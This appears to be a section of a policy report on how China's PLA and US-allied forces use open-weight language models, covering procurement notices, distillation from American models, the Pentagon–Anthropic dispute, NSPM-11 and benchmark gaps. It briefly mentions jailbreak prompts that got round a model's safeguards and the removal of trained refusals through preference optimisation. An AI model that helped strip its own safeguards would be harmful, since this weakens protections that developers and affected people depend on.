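Whether Meta armed a rival by releasing Llama openly also depends on what the researchers would have used otherwise. In 2023 the alternatives may have been noticeably worse, at least for some tasks. By late 2024 China had usable substitutes. The patent application from Geng's institute mentions Llama and several Chinese models, including Qwen and Zhipu's ChatGLM. In October 2024, two months after NORINCO researchers presented their Llama work at a conference, another NORINCO institute applied for a patent on a military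 intelligence model built on ChatGLM. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, published a defence of open release based on this competition, arguing that policymakers should ask whether the world ought to rely on American models or on increasingly capable Chinese ones. That argument is more about influence abroad than about the PLA, which by then could use either.

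## How does the Chinese military use open-weight models now?

Since early 2025, PLA units that want a language model have mostly asked suppliers for Chinese ones, most often DeepSeek's. Most of the evidence comes from notices that the PLA posts online to invite bids. These notices are better evidence of military demand than the ChatBIT paper, because the units behind them have a budget and a task for the model. But a supplier may never deliver the system a unit requests, and soldiers may not use it if it arrives. There is much less evidence of purchases and use than of requests.

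### The move from Llama to Chinese models

The Chinese military's move to open-weight models began before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024, a PLA buyer asked for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) takes this example from a report that two US House committees published on 20 November 2026.

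DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and military buyers quickly adopted it. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, examined six months of notices on the PLA's procurement website and found dozens that specified tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reviewed tenders separately and found a dozen from the PLA that year that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, October 2025). It could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study.

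Cheung and Lau estimate that the website carries about 25,000 notices a day, so the DeepSeek notices are a few dozen among millions. They are decent evidence of which model buyers preferred in 2025, but weak evidence of how much the PLA uses language models overall, especially since secret projects don't appear on a public website.

PLA researchers give mostly practical reasons for liking DeepSeek. They say it needs less computing power and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which American export controls can't cut off. They also welcome what Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty", or independence from Western technology. But some of their technical claims are shaky. One paper that Cheung and Lau cite describes DeepSeek as about an eighth of GPT-4's size and small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and DeepSeek's main models of early 2025 had 671 billion parameters.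 Only the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 could plausibly run on a drone.

By 2026, some buyers wanted more than one model family. In January, according to IANS, a PLA buyer wanted servers for a command system on which developers could use Qwen as well as DeepSeek. In May, apparently also in 2026, it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and models from another Chinese company, MiniMax. All four families had to work on an internal military network with no internet access. A buyer with four families on its own machines can compare them, switch between them and keep working if one developer stops publishing its models.

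It is less clear how closely the developers work with the PLA. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. The PLA could use the published weights without the company's help or knowledge.

According to IANS, the House committees also reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They believed the bureau's work included signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The bureau could download Zhipu's GLM models without a visit, so if the visits were about the models, it may have wanted something that the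 published weights don't provide, such as help adapting them or access to an unreleased version.

### What military units have asked for

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has the largest collections of notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, translated them with the same model, and then read a large subset themselves.

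Their study shows broad demand for AI that speeds up decisions. One buyer wanted software to predict how international events would develop. Another wanted to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA is particularly interested in decision-support software, they argue, because it sees it as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

However, the study is weak evidence on open-weight models. The requests it covers end in December 2024, a month before R1 appeared, and its definition of "AI-related" includes virtual reality, robotics and data storage. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique or task, because many notices were too vague or covered several. They had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which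 suggests experiments and prototypes.

Two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick (2026), updated the evidence that April in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They describe requests for models developed by DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and others. They were arguing for tighter chip controls two days before a congressional committee took up bills on the subject, and they chose their examples to support that case. They also say that public notices can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

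The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, is mainly about American companies that use Chinese models and the risks to their customers. The committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere, and received classified briefings. The PLA's purchasing records are a minor part of the inquiry. The committees' Republican chairmen want tighter federal restrictions on Chinese models.

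The table lists the requests with a reported date.

| Date of request | Purpose | Models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Use and adaptation on an office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025, or 10 July of an unstated year | Cyber training range | DeepSeek, possibly with others | McFaul and Bresnick; IANS |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
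| August 2025 | Translation, document work, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May, apparently 2026 | Offline development of software and agents | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| 2 July, apparently 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

Much of this is office work. The unit behind the August 2025 request wanted DeepSeek to translate, extract key information, answer questions and draft documents. Flight-path analysis and image comparison are more specifically military, but other software might do most of that analysis, with the language model serving as the user interface.

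McFaul and Bresnick also describe two undated requests that come closer to combat. One buyer wanted a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. Another wanted DeepSeek for propaganda and "psychological attack". In its annual report on China's military, covered by DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon similarly judged that language models could help write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor content for influence operations. The PLA may or may not be using them in these ways.

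Sources give different dates for the notice about the cyber range, a practice network on which staff can attack and defend computers without harming real ones. McFaul and Bresnick say that a military unit in Anhui Province published it in March 2025, while IANS gives 10 July, with no year or place. Both quote requirements for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The July notice could be a later round of the same purchase, a similar order from another unit or a mistake. If IANS meant July 2026, it can't be the notice in the CSET analysis, which came out in April 2026. Probasco and colleagues found that the notices in their own collection were no longer online, so outsiders may struggle to settle the question. Until then, it is safer to count one cyber range than two. An automated attacker on a range may only be there to give trainees a realistic opponent, so it doesn't prove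 that the PLA uses DeepSeek against real networks.

The request for sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips under US export controls, shows the rough scale of such work. Each chip has 80 GB of memory, for a total of 1,280 GB. Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion parameters usually takes slightly less, about 1,120 GB at roughly 16 bytes per parameter. The chips would be almost useless for frontier training, because at the speed assumed earlier for a good data-centre chip, sixteen of them would need about 74 years to match the computation used to train Qwen3-Max. The laboratory was evidently planning to use or adapt models that others had trained.

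The same request also suggests that the PLA hadn't entirely abandoned Llama. "DeepSeek-70B" was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's outputs to improve its reasoning, since that was DeepSeek's only model with 70 billion parameters at the time.

### What the PLA has bought, and what it uses

Contract awards are better evidence than requests, but researchers have found fewer of them. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, less than a third of the number of requests that Probasco and colleagues found for the same two years. Awards that the PLA never announced may account for some of the gap. The contracts were awarded too early to include anything built on R1.

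The main evidence on DeepSeek contracts comes from Cheung and Lau, who found that private companies had won most of them. This isn't true of military AI in general, where eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards in CSET's data were state-owned companies or defence research institutions. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, points out that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two awards were newer vendors with no declared state ownership. Both findings can be true if many private firms win a few contracts each. Sun suggests that free weights help such firms because suppliers can all use the same model and now compete only on how fast they can turn it into a working product.

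One of those suppliers, Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees, won some of the largest DeepSeek contracts and had clearance for secret projects. In February 2026, the Cyberspace Force's procurement department banned it from all military contracts for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. Sun concludes that the volume of contracts is a poor measure of capability, but doesn't report whether the company's earlier systems worked.

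There is even less evidence of use. Cheung and Lau write that some pilot projects are under way. The clearest named example comes from the arms industry. In 2025, a senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who had helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek for research. In February 2025, NORINCO unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. The Taipei Times describes it as powered by DeepSeek. The unveiling doesn't show that any unit has the vehicle, or what part of the driving a language model does. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products in the records it reviewed, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

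The most quoted performance figure comes from Xi'an Technological University. Its researchers said that a DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is odd, because planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds, day and night, to finish in 48 hours. The system would have assessed more than 200 a second, which leaves little time for a language model to reason about each one. Probably either ordinary simulation software did most of the calculation or the assessments were very brief.

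There is good evidence that PLA units want DeepSeek and similar models, some evidence that they have paid for them, and very little evidence of whether or how they use them. Secrecy is part of the reason, since a translation tool on an isolated network could be in daily use without leaving any public trace.

### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers have published their own reservations. According to Cheung and Lau, even institutions that support DeepSeek want its claimed cost and speed advantages confirmed in military testing before anyone relies on them.

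Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 670 GB, so it needs a server with several data-centre chips. A drone using it would have to reach that server over a radio link, which an enemy would try to jam.

The PLA researchers thought DeepSeek's V3 model was a better fit for small vehicles, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau call V3 "more compact", which is misleading because DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of V3 and the two have the same number of parameters. V3 is quicker mainly because it answers without first writing out long reasoning. Choosing it would save time on each decision but lose some quality, and the model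 would still be too large to run on a small vehicle.

Defence research institutes also criticised the testing. Response times fluctuated, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and there were too few trials for statistical confidence. A model that makes a serious mistake in one of every eight target assignments would still have a 7% chance of completing 20 trials without one, since (7/8)²⁰ is about 0.07. A few dozen trials may be enough to approve a tool for drafting reports, where an officer reads the result, but they are far too few to approve a weapon.

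Other analysts worry that an open software ecosystem could expose code, leak data or let an adversary tamper with a model. They also worry that commanders won't be able to follow the reasoning behind a lethal decision, or say who is responsible for it.

These doubts concern models from early 2025, and DeepSeek and its rivals have since released much better ones. A stronger model might well give steadier tactical advice, but it is less clear that it would solve the other problems. The best models still tend to be too big for a small drone, and an army has to run its own trials whichever model it picks. A state that trained a frontier model for its forces would face both problems too.

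### Training small models on American outputs

Some Chinese military researchers have also drawn on closed American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in July 2026, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). Sunny Cheung, who had earlier written about ChatBIT, analysed more than 60 of the papers in a separate article, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). Both articles are about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

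Researchers at PLA Unit 96941 wanted a model to summarise software code, but judged outside companies' models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code that presumably wasn't secret, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that would run entirely inside military networks. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. AsiaOne describes the unit as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung infers from its number that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

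Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They had OpenAI's InstructGPT generate eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand before training their own model. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a text-classification model that they proposed using to monitor social media. Anthropic says it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and warns that models distilled from another model's outputs may lack that model's safeguards.

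Not all of the more than 80 documents involve copying from American companies. A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video when communications were cut, and researchers at the Academy of Military Science did something similar for target recognition at sea. As AsiaOne describes them, neither example involves an American language model. Cheung also finds that most papers on surveillance describe distilling Chinese models. At least three of the notes in Cheung's article seem to point to the wrong papers.

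The researchers relied on outputs from closed American models, which is some evidence that public weights alone did not meet their needs. But Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after it is done, which would put these experiments in 2023 and 2024, when open models were further behind.

Researchers who chose GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku as teachers were probably looking for cheap, convenient training data more than for frontier ability. GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model by March 2023, and the open-weight Mixtral matched it on most standard tests by the end of that year. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest of the three Claude 3 models that Anthropic released in March 2024.

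A PLA team starting the same project today could use Kimi or DeepSeek as the teacher. It could run the teacher on a closed network, give it secret code and record the probabilities behind each answer, none of which OpenAI would allow. For a task like summarising code, closed American models now offer little that open-weight models don't.

Cheung suggests that demand for closed models will last because the most valuable thing to distill is the step-by-step reasoning of the strongest models, which is expensive to develop and is where American laboratories lead most clearly. Because of the publication delay, he treats the papers as showing the minimum that Chinese researchers can now do. If PLA teams are distilling the frontier models of 2026, papers on that work may not appear until 2027 or 2028, if at all.

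The PLA may also depend on American frontier training indirectly, through the Chinese models it downloads. In April 2026, the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and the House committees made similar accusations against major Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 this way. Cheung cites a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Qwen-Max, after prompts designed to get round its safeguards, identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a model can also pick up those names from the many web pages that contain text by American chatbots. Cheung calls distillation's role in China's AI industry important but "not decisive".

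This indirect dependence matters more for a restraint on frontier training than a few papers on GPT-3.5 do. McFaul and Bresnick observe that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government develop the country's most capable models. The PLA already manages without training its own frontier models, but only because companies in China keep publishing better ones, perhaps with the help of outputs from American models. A restraint that bound both China and the United States could end that free supply of improvements.

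## How do the United States and its allies use open-weight models for defence?

The American armed forces rely mainly on closed models, though American companies also offer them open-weight ones. The PLA's public notices show nearly the opposite preference. One likely reason for the difference is that American forces can buy the most capable closed models from companies in their own country, so they have less need for open-weight ones. In 2026, however, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and had to replace a closed model that much of its classified work depended on.

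### Meta's change of policy and Defense Llama

Until November 2024, Meta's published terms barred military use of Llama. That month, days after the news about ChatBIT, Meta made an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg named fourteen companies that would bring Llama to the government, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Amazon Web Services.

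Meta's exception permitted American forces to use models that anyone in the Pentagon could already download. The Army centre that developed TRACLM had built one version by fine-tuning Llama 2 before Meta changed its terms, though Meta may have agreed to this privately. Contractors probably gained more from the exception, because licences constrain them more.

Most of the uses Clegg described were routine. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it for code, data analysis and business processes. The exception was Scale AI, a training-data company, which was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg was promoting Meta's product and gave no results for any of these projects.

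Scale announced its model, Defense Llama, on the same day that Meta changed its policy. Scale built it by further training Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and the ethical use of AI. The company offered it only inside controlled government systems.

There is little public evidence of how good Defense Llama is. The best-known example is a Scale advertisement that showed a chatbot recommending guided bombs for destroying a concrete building with little collateral damage. Weapons experts told the news site The Intercept that the advice was worthless, partly because nobody could responsibly choose a bomb from so little information. Scale replied that the example did not represent what the deployed model could do. An advertisement is poor evidence of a product's quality either way, and a model from 2024 would be far behind the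 open-weight models of late 2026.

### What Meta allowed allies to do

In late 2024, Meta extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan said in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries.

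Permission to use Llama for defence therefore now depends partly on American foreign policy, although the files are available almost everywhere. Kaplan's list did not include Ukraine, Israel or India, and it did not name Poland individually. Their armed forces could avoid needing permission by using gpt-oss or Qwen, whose Apache licence allows military use.

The governments on Meta's list have permission to use Llama but do not necessarily use it. The only military project Kaplan described was a pilot with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command that uses AI together with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs.

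An allied project that didn't use an American model is better documented. The South Korean defence model that Hanwha Systems helped build is based on Alibaba's Qwen, even though Meta had opened Llama to South Korea by the time the paper appeared in 2026. The team may have chosen its base model before then, but researchers and an arms company in a country militarily allied with the United States were evidently willing to start from Chinese weights. France, by contrast, has made its own arrangements with Mistral.

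### Open-weight developers on classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon agreed to admit Nvidia and Reflection to its classified networks, alongside companies that sell closed models. Reflection is an American startup that set out to build open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. Nvidia is one of its main investors, so the two are not fully independent suppliers.

The agreements show that the Pentagon is willing to involve open-weight developers in secret work, but not how many people use the developers' models or for what. An agreement also lets a company provide support and new versions, which a military unit that simply downloads the weights would not get.

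Palantir, a software company with many defence and intelligence customers, offers a product built on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Its software connects a language model to an organisation's records and controls which records each user can see. With Nemotron, a customer can run both the software and the model on its own machines. Nvidia also releases much of Nemotron's training data, so a security agency can inspect more of how the model was made than it could for most open-weight models.

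Smaller companies have also benefited from the Pentagon's search for new suppliers. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that defence AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors. Open weights let a small company enter this market without paying for frontier training, as EdgeRunner did by basing its laptop model on gpt-oss.

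### What American forces mostly use

The Pentagon's most widely used AI service is GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial language models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon has roughly three million staff, so more than half may have tried it, though the figure doesn't show how often they use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform around the end of August.

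Closed models also do much of the classified work. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps analysts work through intelligence data, used Claude until 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model".

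Having a strong model hasn't been enough to make staff productive. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the fact that staff could not build agents on GenAI.mil, link it to other software or use it inside their email. This is one person's estimate, and the home and office models also differed. But it suggests that some staff could benefit more from better software around the models than from a better model, and the Pentagon could build that software without any frontier training.

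### The dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic allowed military users more than it allowed commercial users, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

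In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

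Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said military contractors could do no business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon argues that the elected government should decide how its forces use AI within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its restrictions, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer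 (2026) argued that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over its lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for its public views and had misused laws meant for other purposes.

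### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to make it. On 27 August, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found that these measures were unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic had not had a fair chance to respond. She also pointed to inconsistencies in the government's position. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a risk, and Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

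The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one under a 2018 supply chain law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

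Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, despite Lin's ruling against the measures she reviewed.

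### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off those products and that Maven had moved months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Replacing a closed model across the Pentagon therefore took about seven months, some weeks longer than the order allowed.

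Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than both. He was a central figure in the dispute and had every reason to call the change a success, so independent tests would be more convincing. But his account shows that the Pentagon chose other companies' closed models when it needed a replacement, even though it had admitted two open-weight developers to its classified networks in May.

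The Pentagon had just called Anthropic a security risk, but some officials apparently still wanted its best models. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's new frontier model, Mythos, around April, when the company was offering it for cyber defence. The agency is part of the Defense Department and one of the most technically expert in the government.

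### What a supplier can and cannot take back

Anthropic gave evidence in Lin's court that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, which contradicted Michael's warning that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic also cannot see the questions military users ask. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can improve it only by training a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to interpret.

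A closed model on a government network is thus much more like a downloaded open-weight model than the term "closed" suggests. The table compares both with a closed model that customers use over the internet.

| Question | Closed model on the developer's servers | Closed model on a government network | Open-weight model on a government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer switch it off? | Yes | Not in Claude's case | No |
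| Can the developer change it? | Yes | Only by supplying a new version | Only by publishing a new version, which users can ignore |
| Does the right to use it depend on a contract? | Yes | Yes | No, under the MIT and Apache licences |
| Can the user retrain it freely? | No | Only if the developer agrees | Yes |
| Can the developer withhold the next model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The remaining differences are important. A supplier of closed models can refuse a sale, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, or decline to renew a contract. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem. An agency with open weights could remove such refusals itself with the preference optimisation described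 earlier, without needing a company's approval.

Open weights would not have removed every concern in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model remained unpredictable. Both points apply equally to an open-weight model, because users can read its weights but usually can't predict from them how it will behave.

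Open weights also do not protect users from a ban by their own government. The president and the defence secretary, not Anthropic, ordered Claude's removal from the Pentagon. They could have issued the same order about a model that the Pentagon had downloaded.

Installed models don't change, which may be the most useful fact in this case for a restraint on frontier training. If the United States agreed to stop frontier training, its forces could keep running the closed models already on their networks, provided that the contracts allowed it, and would not have to switch to open-weight models straight away. They would feel the loss only as the closed models became outdated.

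### What NSPM-11 requires

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces the Biden administration's policy and contains several requirements that affect the choice between open and closed models:

- Agencies must work with companies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national security staff without delay. They had 120 days, or until early October, to update their purchasing so that they could adopt such models quickly from several suppliers.
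- They must adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers. Where commercial products are unsuitable for security or mission reasons, agencies may customise AI or develop it themselves.
- They must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which missions depend. Nobody outside the government may materially modify such a system without its knowledge and approval.

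As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for example when an operation depends on the company. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public text doesn't contain the whole policy.

An open-weight model running on government machines easily meets the requirement on outside control. A closed model can meet it if the agency installs the model on its own network and the contract prevents the supplier from interfering. It is less clear whether refusals that the developer trained into a model count as blocking or degrading it. If they do, agencies using closed models would need the right to retrain them or a supplier willing to remove the refusals, which would make open weights more attractive.

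An agency that used only open-weight models, however, would not meet the memorandum's requirement for the most advanced models, because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The memorandum also calls for "technological overmatch" and a lasting advantage over every adversary. An open-weight model can't provide that by itself, because the PLA can download it on the same day.

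## Which military and intelligence tasks can open-weight models already do?

Open-weight models can already do most of the reading, writing and question-answering that armed forces want from a language model, as long as a person checks the result. They are less dependable on large software projects, and nobody has shown that any language model, open or closed, gives sound advice in a military crisis. Most of the evidence comes from civilian tests or from companies with a product to sell. Very little comes from soldiers using the models in their work.

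### How far open-weight models lag

Several testers compared open and closed models in 2026. Raschka looks for the first day a closed model on the market reached a given open-weight model's score, using scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and publishes its own ranking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index.

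| Tester | Open-weight model | Date | Distance from the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days (337 points against 368) |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 12 points (46 against 58) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | the best available at each time | since January 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points) |

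The points in different rows are on different scales. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to five months on narrow cyber tasks.

How far open-weight models lag depends heavily on the date. On 27 October, when Artificial Analysis published its ranking, the best downloadable models scored 32, 26 points behind the leader. Eight days later, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. An army that relied on open weights would therefore improve when a better model was released and fall behind until the next one.

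These figures all compare released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the frontier could be larger.

### Why benchmark gaps and practical gaps differ

Models with similar scores on a public test can differ widely on practical tasks. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

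GLM-5.2 may have been trained on the public questions, or similar ones, which would raise its score without making it more useful. But the best models also score close to full marks on GPQA, so the test no longer distinguishes them well. The gap was 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems where the best scores are a little further from full marks.

Other comparisons also show open models trailing by more on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October so that 60% of the score came from tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The company also replaced some of its tests at the same time, so the private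 material may not account for the whole change.

The length of a task matters too. Suppose one model gets 98% of steps right and another 95%, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Users would barely notice the difference on a one-step task, but on a 50-step task the better model would succeed 36% of the time and the other 8%.

For simpler work, benchmarks can exaggerate the practical gap between open and closed models. In a comparison by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. Anyone who was satisfied with GPT-4o's summaries has probably been able to download a substitute for two years. Lambert argues in the newsletter Interconnects that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

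Reasoning settings can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points at its maximum reasoning setting, which cost $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting, it cost $0.98 per task and scored 35, well below the 46 scored by the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ministry running the leading closed model at its lowest setting could therefore get worse answers than it would from Kimi.

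### Answering questions on doctrine

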